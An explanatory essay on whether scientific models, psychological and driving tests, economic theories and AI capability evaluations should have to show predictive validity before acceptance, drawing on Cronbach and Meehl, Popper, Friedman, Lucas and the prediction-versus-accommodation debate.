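# Whether predictive validity should be required before accepting scientific models and AI capability evaluations

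## What predictive validity and acceptance mean

Predictive validity is how well a test score or model output forecasts an outcome measured separately and later. Driving tests show why people worry about it. According to the US National Academies' *Predicting High-Risk Drivers* (2025), 97 percent of teenagers pass their driving test within two attempts, yet nearly a third of newly licensed drivers crash within their first year.

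Those two figures come from different studies, and on their own they don't show whether the driving test predicts crashes. Showing that would require comparing people who drove well in the test with people who drove badly, but the crash figure covers only drivers who already held a licence and doesn't separate them by how well they drove in the test. The National Academies judge that current licensing exams have not proved to be strong predictors of safety.

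Philosophers of science have long disputed whether people should require evidence of predictive validity before relying on a theory, a model or a test. Psychologists and drug regulators have their own versions of this dispute, which now also applies to the tests that developers run before releasing an AI system. The two sides often mean different things by "prediction", "validity" and "acceptance", so these terms need defining first.

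### Two senses of prediction

In ordinary speech, a prediction is about something that has not happened yet. Early philosophers of science used the word similarly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), they called a consequence of a theory a prediction if nobody had verified that consequence when the theory was constructed.

Later writers counted a fact as predicted if the theorist had not built the theory to fit it, however long people had known the fact. The usual example is Mercury's orbit, whose closest point to the Sun shifts slightly with each circuit. Astronomers knew about this shift well before Einstein published general relativity, but the philosopher Elie Zahar argued in 1973 that Einstein had not used it to build the theory. If Zahar was right, relativity predicted the shift in the later sense but not in the earlier one.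 The opposite of prediction in the later sense is accommodation, which means building a theory to fit the facts in question.

A result can also be a prediction in the everyday sense and still be partly accommodation. In 2008 the Australian state of Queensland added a video-based hazard perception test to its licensing process. *Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing predict crash involvement?* (Horswill, Hill and Wetton, 2015) compared drivers' results with their crashes over the following year. Drivers who failed were 25 percent more likely to have a crash while driving (parking and reversing did not count), with a 95 percent confidence interval of 6 to 48 percent. The scores came before the crashes, so this is prediction in the everyday sense. However, the pass mark came from a ROC curve, which plots how well each possible cut-off separates drivers who go on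 to crash from those who don't. If the same crashes were used both to set the pass mark and to calculate the 25 percent, part of the result is accommodation, and a new group of drivers would probably show a smaller difference.

### The kinds of validity

Most of the vocabulary for judging tests comes from an American Psychological Association committee of the early 1950s. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes the committee's four types of validity and defends the newest, construct validity.

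They start from the **criterion**, the outcome that the test is supposed to predict. For a driving test the obvious criterion is crashes. To measure predictive validity, an investigator gives people the test, waits, records the criterion for the same people and computes the correlation between the two:

r = cov(X, Y) / (s_X · s_Y)

Here X is the test score, Y is the later outcome, cov(X, Y) is their covariance (how much they rise and fall together), and s_X and s_Y are their standard deviations. The result lies between −1 and 1, and 0 means the score has no linear relationship with the outcome. When the outcome is yes-or-no, such as whether a driver crashes, researchers often report a difference in risk instead, as Horswill and his colleagues did.

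If the investigator records the criterion at about the same time as the test, the correlation measures **concurrent validity**. For example, a licensing authority that wanted to replace part of the road test with a simulator might check whether candidates' simulator scores match an examiner's marks from the same week. A good match would justify the replacement, but it would not show whether either score predicts crashes over the next year.

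**Content validity** is the degree to which the tasks in a test represent the tasks it stands for, and establishing it requires no outcome data. Cronbach and Meehl say that a tester ordinarily establishes it by defining the whole range of tasks and sampling from it systematically. Anyone can see from the route that a road test on quiet streets at noon has poor content validity as a test of driving in general, because it leaves out motorways, rain and darkness.

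**Construct validity** is the degree to which a test measures the attribute it is said to measure. A construct is an attribute that nobody can observe directly. One example is hazard perception, which Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand road agencies, defines as the ability to read the road, identify developing risks and respond to them (*Understanding hazard perception key to improving novice driver safety*, 2026, an announcement of a literature review). Cronbach and Meehl distinguish construct validity from predictive validity with an invented test X, which correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. If the test is used only to predict sweating, researchers need to report only that correlation and a description of the sample. If someone claims that it measures proneness to anxiety, they need further evidence, because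 it might measure academic ambition instead. The anxiety interpretation becomes more plausible if X also correlates with other signs of anxiety and is unrelated to social class and career aims.

**External validity** is the degree to which a result holds in settings other than the one that produced it. Queensland's 25 percent figure comes from new drivers on one state's roads. The National Academies make the same point about their own work on classifying risky drivers. They recommend repeating it with other populations and at other times, and checking it against crash and citation records.

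**Incremental validity** is how much better a test predicts than a simpler forecast that was already available. The Queensland researchers controlled for age, sex and the amount of driving, which an insurer would have on file anyway, so their figure comes close to measuring the test's incremental validity.

None of these measures how much good a test does. SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, reports a study of the separate theory test that the United Kingdom introduced in 1997. New drivers' attitudes and behaviour improved somewhat afterwards, but their crash risk did not fall. This finding is about the effect of introducing the test. High scorers might still crash less than low scorers, since a test could predict crashes well without reducing the total number.

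Requiring predictive validity also assumes that the criterion is more trustworthy than the test, which is sometimes false. Cronbach and Meehl imagine checking a test of "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings, then learning that the psychiatrist rated one patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. That rating is no reason to correct the test. They also give the example of the thermometer, which people first trusted because its readings roughly agreed with what felt hot or cold to the touch. It replaced touch as the standard as its readings proved more regular and a theory of heat came to explain them. Crash records are also an imperfect criterion, since another driver may have caused the crash.

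Psychologists already disagreed in 1955 about how much weight to put on constructs. Anne Anastasi had written that a test can be objectively validated only against a specific criterion, and that any claim beyond it is "pure speculation". Cronbach and Meehl replied that people who use tests in practice can't work within that limit. An employer who only wants to forecast output on one production line doesn't need to know what a block-stacking test measures, as long as the scores track the output. But a counsellor has to forecast behaviour in situations where nobody has ever computed a correlation, and so needs some idea of what the test measures. Their reply is persuasive when a decision concerns new circumstances, but it doesn't show that forecasts based on a construct are accurate. Those forecasts still need to be checked.

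### Belief, acceptance and pursuit

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen argued that a scientist can accept a theory without believing all of it. On his view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, the scientist need only believe that the theory is empirically adequate, meaning that everything it implies about observable things and events is true. Belief in its unobservable parts, such as electrons, is optional. Accepting a theory also means committing to keep working within it and to use its resources to deal with new phenomena. Acceptance in this sense comes in degrees.

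L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished belief from acceptance differently. Dellsén's *Reconstructed Empiricism* quotes his 1992 definitions, in which to believe something is to be disposed to feel it true, and to accept it is to adopt a policy of including it "among one's premisses for deciding what to do or think in a particular context". A defence lawyer can accept, for the purposes of the trial, that her client is innocent while feeling sure that he is guilty. She can choose to accept his innocence even though she could hardly choose to feel that he is innocent. Soter's *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* similarly describes acceptance as taking a proposition as a premise in practical deliberation and action.

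The choice of definition affects whether accepting a theory calls for predictive evidence. Van Fraassen's acceptance involves a belief that the theory's observable consequences, including future ones, will turn out true, so someone who accepts a theory in his sense can hardly dismiss a request for predictive evidence. Cohen's acceptance requires no such belief. Dellsén imagines a devout biologist who uses natural selection in all her explanations and predictions but cannot bring herself to believe any of it, even about observable matters. She accepts the theory in Cohen's sense, but that leaves open whether she needed predictive evidence first. Cohen's definition also fits institutions better, because a licensing authority can adopt a policy of treating passes as proof of competence even though it has no feelings about them. It allows acceptance for limited purposes too. Dellsén notes that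 one may treat Newton's mechanics as given for basic calculations but not when working out a star's parallax.

Neither definition covers working on an idea without relying on it, which Larry Laudan called pursuit. According to *Scientific Promise* (Fischer, 2026), Laudan wanted to explain how a new theory can get started. If scientists may use only well-tested theories, and theories become well tested only through use, then no new theory can qualify. He answered that the reasons for working on a theory differ from the reasons for treating it as true. When John Dalton proposed his atomic theory, chemists already had a rival theory, elective affinities, with a century of support. Dalton's theory faced serious problems, but it implied that substances combine in fixed ratios. This gave chemists many things to measure, which made the theory worth pursuing well before they had good reason to accept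 it.

*Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) argues that pursuit needs different criteria from acceptance, because scientists who applied the same criteria more leniently would still always end up working on the best-established theory. Laudan's criterion for pursuit was the rate at which a line of research solves new problems. Fischer objects that a brand-new theory has no rate to measure, so the criterion cannot explain why the first few scientists took it up. This is a problem for Laudan's criterion, but it does not undermine the distinction between pursuit and acceptance. Requiring predictive success is at least coherent as a condition on acceptance, but it would be self-defeating as a condition on pursuit, because only pursuit can produce the evidence.

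### Capability, propensity and clearance

The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models. These programs are trained on very large amounts of text, and they answer questions and increasingly carry out tasks on a computer. A **capability evaluation** tests what such a system can do when the testers try hard to draw out its best performance, for instance by giving it tools, better instructions or repeated attempts. **Propensity** is what the system tends to do in given circumstances. A driving test is mainly a test of capability. The examiner learns whether the candidate can keep to the speed limit, but not much about how the candidate will drive late at night with friends in the car.

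**Clearance** is a decision to release an AI system, or to keep using it, based partly on evaluation results. It is acceptance in Cohen's sense because the developer or regulator takes the results as a premise and acts on them. The criterion depends on the evaluation's purpose, and may be how well the system does its users' work, what a determined user manages to get from it, or how often it misbehaves after release.

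AI researchers have borrowed the psychologists' terms with some changes. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) use "criterion" for anything directly measurable, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular algebra textbook, whether or not it lies in the future. They use "predictive validity" in its older sense, for whether an evaluation can predict downstream outcomes. According to a policy brief from the same group, Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), people now treat scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) as a proxy for real-world usefulness, often without enough evidence that the proxy holds.

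### Three versions of the requirement

The **strict version** requires demonstrated predictive success before acceptance. The nineteenth-century scientists John Herschel and William Whewell held something like it for theories about unobservable things. Critics had complained that a theorist can always adjust such a theory to fit the known facts, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both men responded by requiring success with new facts. Karl Popper and the economist Milton Friedman later tied acceptance to prediction in their own ways. In Queensland, the strict version would have kept the hazard test out of licensing until someone had linked its scores to crashes. The state could have looked for that link by running a trial in which the scores had no consequences and then waiting a year. It is harder to decide how much success is enough, and the strict version can't be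 applied without such a threshold. For example, a 25 percent difference in risk, which might really be 6 percent, is a demonstrated but modest success.

On the **evidential version**, predictive success is one weighty kind of support among several. Queensland could then have introduced its test because of its content or a good account of what hazard perception is, and later used the crash data to adjust its confidence in the test. This version is close to predictivism, the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when the theory was made to fit it, but a person can hold either view without the other. Someone might think that successful predictions strongly support a theory and also that facts the theorist already knew support it just as strongly. The weakness of the evidential version is that an authority that likes a test for other reasons can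 always judge that those reasons outweigh a poor record of prediction.

The **purpose-relative version** requires predictive success only for the outcome on which the decision depends. It draws support from the testing profession's own standards, which Salaudeen and colleagues report define validity as the support that evidence and theory give to an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. If a theory test is meant only to check that drivers know the road signs, it just needs to cover the signs well, and crash records are unnecessary. If the authority defends the same test as a way to keep dangerous drivers off the road, crash records are essential. This version also requires someone to name the outcome in advance, and an authority could make the requirement easy to meet by naming one that its test already predicts.

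## The argument that predictive success is the test of a theory

The case for the strict version, on which nobody should accept a theory before its predictions have succeeded, draws on several philosophers who disagreed about parts of it. It runs as follows:

1. Theorists can always adjust a hypothesis until it fits the facts they already know.
2. A good fit with known facts therefore can't expose an error in the hypothesis. Only a risky prediction, meaning one that could easily have failed, can do that.
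3. Nobody should accept a hypothesis until it has survived a test that could have exposed an error in it.
4. So nobody should accept a theory until some of its risky predictions have come true.

Writers often leave step 3 unstated. Without it, the argument shows that risky predictions are useful tests but gives no reason to wait for the results before relying on a theory.

### From Whewell to Lakatos

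According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Whewell required a theory to succeed with new facts because he thought no theory could predict a surprising result correctly by chance, so one that did must be true.

John Stuart Mill rejected this argument in 1843, writing that successful predictions are "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" and that it was strange for scientific thinkers to attach much importance to them. One of his examples was the theory that light is a vibration in an invisible fluid, the ether. Mill argued that if light behaves like a vibration in all the ways physicists have checked, nobody should be amazed when it does so in another way.

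The later history of the ether counts against Whewell. The wave theory of light, which assumed an ether, implied that a small round object should have a bright spot in the middle of its shadow. Physicists looked and found the spot, but they have since abandoned the ether. A surprising prediction can therefore succeed even though part of the theory behind it is false. This doesn't damage the numbered argument, in which predictive success is a condition for accepting a theory, not proof that it is true.

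Karl Popper gave the best-known account of risky prediction. He held that a confirmation counts only if people who didn't know the theory would have expected something incompatible with it. He thought Freud's psychoanalysis and Marx's theory of history made no such risky predictions, because their supporters could explain any outcome afterward. He contrasted them with Einstein's relativity, which implied specific observations that might not have occurred.

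For Popper, a theory was scientific if it made a risky prediction, even if the prediction then failed. To be accepted, it also had to survive its tests, and even then scientists should accept it only tentatively, until some later prediction failed. A theory whose risky predictions nobody has yet checked is therefore scientific by Popper's standard but doesn't meet the strict requirement.

Popper also denied that any number of successes makes a theory even probable, because he agreed with David Hume that past observations can't support claims about the future. This leaves him without a good reason for step 3. If passing past tests gives no reason to expect further success, it is hard to see why an engineer should use a tested theory of bridges rather than an untested one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Popper could not reconcile the two positions. Anyone who defends the strict version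 has to disagree with him and treat past success as some evidence about the future.

Imre Lakatos developed Popper's approach by judging whole research programmes. A programme has a "hard core" of claims that its supporters keep throughout, and a "protective belt" of other assumptions that they adjust when observations conflict with its predictions. Lakatos called a programme theoretically progressive if each new version predicts some unexpected fact, and empirically progressive if such predictions lead to discoveries. One programme supersedes another if it is more empirically progressive over the long run. Lakatos permitted the adjustments criticised in step 1 as long as they lead to new predictions that succeed, but he set no limit on how long scientists should wait for that success.

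### Friedman's version

Milton Friedman proposed a version of the requirement for economics in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). Critics had complained that economic theory makes false assumptions, such as that managers work out exactly which level of output would bring the most profit. Friedman replied that the realism of such assumptions is not a separate test of a theory. He argued that economists should judge a theory by "its predictive power" for the class of phenomena it is meant to explain. They should reject it if its predictions fail often, or more often than a rival's, and otherwise accept it, with more confidence if it has survived many chances to fail.

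Friedman also counted predictions about the past. If a hypothesis implies that something happened in 1906, and an economist who doesn't know whether it happened finds in the records that it did, he considered the prediction successful. His requirement is therefore much easier to meet than one that makes economists wait years for new events.

Friedman pointed out that every theory leaves things out. A completely realistic theory of the wheat market would include the colour of each trader's eyes. Economists ignore eye colour and include costs, but they can't justify this just by observing that businesses differ in their costs, because people differ in eye colour too. They have to check how much worse their predictions become when they leave each one out. Friedman concluded that the only way to find out whether an assumption is realistic enough is to see whether the theory predicts accurately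 enough. He therefore rejected testing economic theories by asking managers how they made decisions, which he compared to testing theories of longevity by asking people in their eighties why they have lived so long.

Friedman admitted that predictive success never narrows the possible hypotheses to one. Suppose a tax on some product raises its price by exactly the amount of the tax. A competitive market could produce this result, but so could a monopoly facing the right pattern of demand. This is a problem for the numbered argument, because if theorists can always find several hypotheses that fit the known facts, they can also find several that fit those facts plus a successful prediction. The best reply is that further predictions can still rule out some of the rivals, and Friedman would choose among the rest by simplicity and fruitfulness.

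Friedman compared theories with their rivals, so a theory that predicts badly can still win if the others predict worse. The result depends on which rivals economists consider. Khan (2005), in *Friedman's Methodology*, objects that Friedman considered too few, leaving out Joseph Schumpeter's theory of the innovating firm and the Marxian theory of capital accumulation. The Marxian theory had made the striking prediction that competition would lead to concentrated industries. Khan's complaint about how Friedman applied his rule is fair, but economists could meet it by adding the missing theories to the comparison.

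### What a failed prediction refutes

Step 2 assumes that a failed prediction exposes an error in the hypothesis. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that physicists can't derive a prediction from a single hypothesis. They also need assumptions about their instruments, the surroundings and other theories. If H is the hypothesis, A₁ to Aₙ are the other assumptions and O is the predicted observation, then the reasoning is:

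(H and A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) implies O

If O turns out false, at least one item in the brackets is false, but the failure alone doesn't reveal which.

By the 1840s, Uranus had drifted from the path that astronomers calculated from Newton's law of gravitation and the known planets. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England both kept Newton's law and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. In September 1846, Johann Galle at the Berlin observatory found Neptune within one degree of where Le Verrier had told him to look.

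Le Verrier then found a similar problem with Mercury. In 1859 he reported that the point in its orbit closest to the Sun was shifting about 38 arcseconds per century faster than Newton's law and the known planets implied. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree, and later astronomers put the excess at about 43.) He again suggested unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit, and an amateur astronomer soon claimed to have seen a planet there. Astronomers called it Vulcan and searched for it for decades, but nobody could confirm a sighting. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the shift without an extra planet.

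When Uranus and Mercury departed from their predicted orbits, astronomers assumed an undiscovered planet was responsible. They were right about Uranus, but the prediction for Mercury failed because Newton's law was wrong. In 1859 they could not have learned this from any rule about failed predictions.

The best reply is that scientists can test the other assumptions separately. Popper called a repair "ad hoc" if nobody could test it except against the problem that prompted it. Neither Neptune nor Vulcan was an ad hoc repair by this definition, because astronomers could look for both planets. In Lakatos's terms, both repairs were theoretically progressive because they predicted something new, but only Neptune was also empirically progressive, because astronomers found it.

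This reply works when the other assumptions are easy to test, though it may take a long time. For 56 years after Le Verrier's report, astronomers kept using a law they knew gave the wrong answer for Mercury. That was reasonable, because the law predicted the other planets' movements very well and nobody had a better one. Friedman's rule permits this because it compares theories with their rivals. A rule requiring scientists to drop a theory after any failed prediction would have forced them to abandon Newton's law with nothing to replace it.

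*Friedman and Machlup on the Significance of Testing Economic Assumptions* (Melitz, 1965) describes an example of Friedman's. In a vacuum near the Earth's surface, an object falls 16t² feet in t seconds. The formula also works well for a compact ball dropped from a roof, where the air pressure is about 15 pounds per square inch, but it is far off for a feather. Friedman concluded that 15 pounds is close enough to zero for a ball but not for a feather, and that only the success or failure of the prediction can show this.

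Melitz objects that the feather's slow fall might equally mean that the law is wrong. Readers find Friedman's interpretation obvious only because they already know about air resistance. If investigators could always blame a failed prediction on the surroundings, they could never find evidence against any hypothesis. Melitz proposes that the further the real conditions are from the assumed ones, the less weight investigators should give the result, whether the prediction succeeded or failed. On this view, they have to check the assumptions to know how much weight to give it.

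### Looking under the hood

Friedman's critics cared most about a different kind of assumption, such as profit maximisation, from which economists derive the hypothesis itself. Daniel Hausman, in *Why Look Under the Hood?* (1992), argues that Friedman's reason for ignoring evidence about these assumptions rests on a bad inference. Friedman starts from the claim that a good hypothesis predicts correctly within its intended domain, and infers that checking those predictions is the only way to tell whether a hypothesis is good.

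Hausman compares judging a theory to buying a used car. A good used car drives safely, economically and comfortably, but it doesn't follow that a road test is the only way to find out whether a car is good. A buyer who could easily check all of the car's future performance would have no reason to look under the hood. Real buyers get only a short drive, so they also look at the engine for signs of how the car will perform later. Economists are in a similar position because they have seen only some of a theory's predictions tested.

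Melitz explains why a false assumption can matter even when a hypothesis has predicted well so far. A false statement can have true consequences. For example, "all animals can fly" correctly implies that winged animals can fly in many circumstances. But a false assumption must also have some false consequences, and the hypothesis may include one that hasn't yet caused a failed prediction. Evidence against the assumption is therefore a reason to be less confident in future predictions, although it doesn't refute the hypothesis.

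A defender of Friedman can reply that inspections depend on past predictive success, because mechanics know which faults matter only from seeing cars with those faults break down. This reply is right about where the knowledge comes from, but it supports Hausman on the practical question. A mechanic who has learned from other cars can find a worn brake pipe in this one before it fails, and the buyer would be foolish to ignore the warning just because the test drive went well.

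Friedman conceded that assumptions could sometimes provide "indirect evidence" for a hypothesis, and that people may have to judge a hypothesis before anyone can test its predictions properly. Economists have mostly remembered his argument without these concessions. In *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, Mäki describes Friedman's essay as a mix of ambiguous and inconsistent ingredients from which readers can construct several positions.

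Herbert Simon, in *Testability and Approximation* (1963), adds that an assumption is sometimes easier to check than the prediction. Economists say that firms in a market end up at the prices and quantities that maximise their profits. Simon argues that nobody has checked this directly, because researchers are no better than firms at working out where the maximum lies. But researchers can study whether managers make the necessary calculations, and Simon thinks the evidence overwhelmingly shows that they don't. He recommends finding out how managers decide and building a new theory of markets from that. Friedman could answer that economists can test other consequences, such as how prices respond to a tax, without knowing where the maximum is. But rival theories may imply the same response, as Friedman's own tax example shows.

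All this counts against the claim that only a risky prediction can expose an error. Someone could defend the claim by counting a check on an assumption as another prediction. The assumption that managers calculate their best output implies something about what researchers will find when they study managers, and Hausman says these findings test the theory as much as market prices do. But this defense means giving up Friedman's restriction that a theory be tested only against the phenomena it is meant to explain, which was his reason for ignoring surveys of managers.

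### When policy changes

The Phillips curve, which relates unemployment to inflation, shows why success on past data may not last. Picchio recounts in *When the "Realism of Assumptions" Mattered* that lower unemployment reliably went with higher inflation in the 1950s and 1960s, so economists could use one to predict the other. Many concluded that a government could keep unemployment down by increasing the money supply and accepting higher inflation.

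Friedman disagreed in his presidential address to the American Economic Association, published in 1968. He argued that when a government increases the money supply, businesses at first sell more and hire more people. Workers accept the wages offered because they expect prices to stay the same. Later they notice that their pay buys less than they expected, and they demand higher wages. Unemployment then returns to its old level, but inflation stays higher. Friedman thought the initial effects would last between two and five years.

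Inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s, and the economists Gregory Mankiw and Ricardo Reis count Friedman's warning among the greatest forecasting successes in macroeconomics. But the episode was not a clean test of his explanation. Keynesian economists, whose models had included the Phillips curve, pointed to other causes, such as the jump in oil prices. The historian James Forder also disputes the standard account of what economists had believed about the curve.

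Picchio argues that Friedman broke his own rule when he attacked the Phillips curve. The curve was still predicting well, and his objections concerned what workers believe about prices. It was meant to predict unemployment and inflation rates, so workers' beliefs were not among the phenomena it had to predict. A Keynesian could have cited Friedman's 1953 essay to reply that the curve simply assumes people don't adjust to inflation, and that it doesn't matter whether this assumption is realistic.

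Friedman has a better reply than Picchio allows. In his essay, he describes the task of economics as predicting "the consequences of any change in circumstances". The curve had predicted well while inflation was fairly low, but it had not passed a test of what happens when a government deliberately keeps inflation high. Friedman was offering a rival hypothesis about that case, which his rule permits. But this reply doesn't explain why anyone should have believed him in 1968, before the evidence arrived. The main reason to believe him then was that his account of workers was more realistic, and he had told economists in his essay to give realism little weight.

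Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), turned the point about expectations into a general criticism of economic models. These models had the form:

y_(t+1) = F(y_t, x_t, θ, ε_t)

Here y_t is the state of the economy in period t, x_t is a set of outside influences that includes government policy, and ε_t is a random shock. θ is a set of numbers that economists estimate from past data, such as the share of extra income that people spend. To forecast the effect of a new policy, economists changed x and kept θ the same. Lucas objected that θ reflects people's decisions, which depend on what they expect the government to do. If the policy changes and people understand the change, θ will change too.

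Lucas did not deny that econometric models forecast well over short periods. But forecasters often re-estimated their equations, and they adjusted their forecasts when recent errors all ran in one direction, so the forecasts could stay accurate even as the equations' parameters drifted. Lucas therefore held that short-term accuracy is no evidence that a model can predict the effects of a new policy.

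His account of the Phillips curve shows how this happens. He imagined sellers who see the price of their own goods rise but can't immediately tell how much of the rise is general inflation. They produce more only when prices rise faster than they expected. In simplified form:

output = normal output + a × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose a is 0.5, and inflation has averaged 2 percent for so long that everyone expects that rate. In a year when inflation reaches 4 percent, output is 1 percent above normal. An economist with many years of such data would find that each extra point of inflation goes with half a percent more output, and could use this pattern to forecast output well. If the government then makes 4 percent the usual rate, people come to expect 4 percent, the term in brackets averages zero, and the extra output disappears.

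The mistake can also make a policy look weaker than it is. Economists had estimated how much an investment tax credit would increase firms' spending on equipment, assuming that firms expected the credit to be permanent. Lucas considered a credit that is typically absent for five years and then available for one. Firms would hurry to invest while it lasted, and he calculated that introducing it would raise investment about 4.5 times as much as if firms expected it to be permanent, or somewhat less if firms take time to adjust.

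A similar thing could happen with a driving test. If Queensland had first run its hazard perception test as a trial in which the scores had no consequences, learners would have had no reason to practise for it. A strong link between scores and crashes in the trial might have weakened once learners' licences depended on passing.

Economists responded to Lucas by building expectations into their forecasts. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* describes a way to simulate a new policy in an existing model while letting people's expectations respond to it. The method assumes that people's expectations are rational, so its results are only as reliable as that assumption. The strategy that Lucas and Thomas Sargent proposed for evaluating policies may be open to the same criticism. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*,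 credits three other economists with showing that it is.

Supporters of the strict version can accept all of Lucas's argument and require a model to predict what happens after the policy changes. This is their best reply, and it brings them close to the purpose-relative version. But nobody can observe the effects of a new policy before someone tries it. Until then, a government has only evidence from other places and times and some account of how people will respond. If it can't accept such an account until the account has correctly predicted those effects, it can never use one to choose a new policy. Keeping the old policy doesn't avoid this problem, because that choice also depends on predicting what will happen if nothing changes.

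## Whether predicted facts support a theory more than facts it was built to fit

When nobody can yet check a theory's predictions, the only evidence for it is already known facts, which the theorist may have used to build it. Under the evidential version of the requirement, such facts count in a theory's favour, but successful predictions carry a lot of weight. Predictivists think predictions deserve that weight because they believe a fact supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it.

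In *State of the field*, Douglas and Magnus imagine a scientist who secretly gathers evidence, adjusts her theory to fit it and then publicly predicts the same result. Most people would say she has cheated. But if prediction gives a theory no extra support, she has lied only about an unimportant detail, and the result supports her theory as much as if she had honestly predicted it.

### Two kinds of novelty and two kinds of predictivism

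The two senses of prediction correspond to two kinds of novelty. A fact is **temporally novel** if nobody knew it when the theorist proposed the theory, like the bright spot that the wave theory of light predicted. It is **use-novel** if the theorist did not build the theory to fit it. If Zahar was right about Einstein, the shift in Mercury's orbit was use-novel for general relativity.

Most recent writers prefer use-novelty, because temporal novelty makes a theory's support depend on accidents of timing. Relativity would fit Mercury's orbit no better if astronomers had first measured the orbit's shift in 1916. But use-novelty is harder to establish, since it depends on what the theorist was thinking. Schindler, in *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*, finds no evidence that scientists mention or ask about this when they assess a theory. He points out that temporal novelty at least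 guarantees use-novelty, because nobody can tailor a theory to a fact that nobody knows.

Predictivists also disagree about why prediction matters. Suppose two economists independently write down the same formula for house prices, and it fits last year's sales well. One of them had studied those sales and the other had never seen them. A **strong predictivist** thinks prediction is better in itself, so the sales support the formula more when it comes from the economist who hadn't seen them. A **weak predictivist** thinks prediction is only a sign of something else, such as a good understanding of the housing market. Someone who could check that understanding directly wouldn't need to know that one of the economists had predicted the sales.

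Dellsén (2025) objects in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* that strong predictivism gives a mysterious importance to how a hypothesis originated. The two economists have the same formula and the same sales figures, so it is hard to see what could make one economist's formula better supported, other than how it was devised. Philosophers have therefore mostly defended weak predictivism.

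### Maher's coin tosses

A widely discussed argument for predictivism comes from *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher, 1988). Someone tosses an ordinary-looking coin 99 times while a woman writes down the results, which look random. She then reads out her list and predicts that the 100th toss will be heads. In a second version, a man predicts all 100 results before anyone tosses the coin. The first 99 tosses match his predictions, and his prediction for the 100th is also heads.

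The people Maher asked thought the 100th toss had about a one-half chance of being heads in the woman's case, but was nearly certain to be heads in the man's. They reasoned that she was probably guessing the last toss, while his 99 correct calls were strong evidence that he could predict tosses reliably.

Some invented numbers show how strong this evidence is. Suppose there is initially one chance in a billion that the man has a perfectly reliable method, and that otherwise he is guessing. A guesser gets all 99 tosses right with probability (1/2)⁹⁹, or about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹. If p is the initial chance of a reliable method, then Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives its chance after the 99 tosses as:

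p / (p + (1 − p) × (1/2)⁹⁹)

If p is one in a billion, the chance that he was just lucky is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁰. The woman would have read out the 99 results correctly whether or not she had a reliable method, so her chance of having one stays at one in a billion, and the chance of heads stays at about one half.

After only 10 correct calls, the chance that the man had a reliable method would still be about one in a million. He would need 30 correct calls before a reliable method became more likely than luck.

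Maher derives the advantage of prediction from a list of assumptions and shows that it can disappear without them. One assumption is that people aren't already certain whether the method is reliable. If everyone knows that both people are guessing, heads has a one-half chance in both cases. He also imagines an experimenter who tosses the coin 100 times in advance and shows someone the first 99 results only if the 100th was heads. Being shown the results is then evidence for heads, so accommodation supports heads more than prediction does.

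### Lange's alternating coin

Marc Lange changed one detail of the story so that the 99 tosses alternate perfectly between tails and heads, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. One person has seen the tosses and the other has predicted them, and both say the pattern will continue. There is now little or no reason to trust one more than the other about the 100th toss.

Lange explains the difference using arbitrary conjunctions, which are sets of claims where learning that one is true gives no reason to believe the others, such as "the Sun is made of helium and 17 is a prime number". A random-looking list of coin tosses seems to be an arbitrary conjunction too, but if someone predicts 99 of its entries correctly, something probably connects them, even if nobody can see what. When the tosses alternate, everyone can see the pattern, so they learn nothing new from a successful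 prediction.

The arithmetic gives the same result. Before any tosses, a person might give one chance in a billion that the coin is rigged to alternate between heads and tails. Ninety-nine alternating tosses would make this almost certain, even for someone who thought of trick coins only after seeing the tosses. But nobody could give one chance in a billion to every possible trick coin, because there are about 6 × 10²⁹ sequences of 99 tosses and the probabilities would add up to far more than 1. The chance that the coin is rigged to produce one particular random-looking sequence must therefore be far smaller, and 99 matching tosses are not enough to make it likely.

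Lange's example counts against strong predictivism, since one person still predicts and the other still accommodates, yet the advantage disappears. It fits weak predictivism well. Lange also suggests that scientists who build theories to fit known facts tend to produce arbitrary conjunctions, which would explain why people distrust accommodation. He cites the physicist Hendrik Lorentz, who explained the failure to detect motion through the ether by supposing that moving objects contract. Neither the contraction nor the rest of Lorentz's theory gained support from evidence for the other.

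### Accommodated facts can support a theory

Some philosophers have gone further than predictivism and claimed that facts never support a theory built to fit them. Ronald Giere argued that such facts "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis", so their fit with the hypothesis is no evidence that it is true. This is close to step 2 of the argument for the strict version, which is that a good fit with known facts can't expose an error.

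Colin Howson answered with the example of an urn containing an unknown mixture of black and white tickets. Suppose someone draws 1,000 tickets, putting each one back before drawing the next, and 620 are black. They then use these draws to form the hypothesis that between 59 and 65 percent of the tickets are black. By ordinary statistical standards, the draws still support the hypothesis very well. Howson also thought Giere had confused the experiment, which could have come out differently, with its result, which can't change once it is in.

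In an even simpler example from Deborah Mayo, a teacher averages her students' scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test, and gets 1,100. She has built the hypothesis "the class average is 1,100" from the scores, and she would have found an average that fitted them whatever they had been. But if the class average were not 1,100, these scores would not have produced that figure. Mayo concludes that Giere's argument depends on an ambiguity in "the fit was guaranteed". Although the teacher was bound to find some hypothesis that fitted the scores, the one she found could not have fitted them if it were false.

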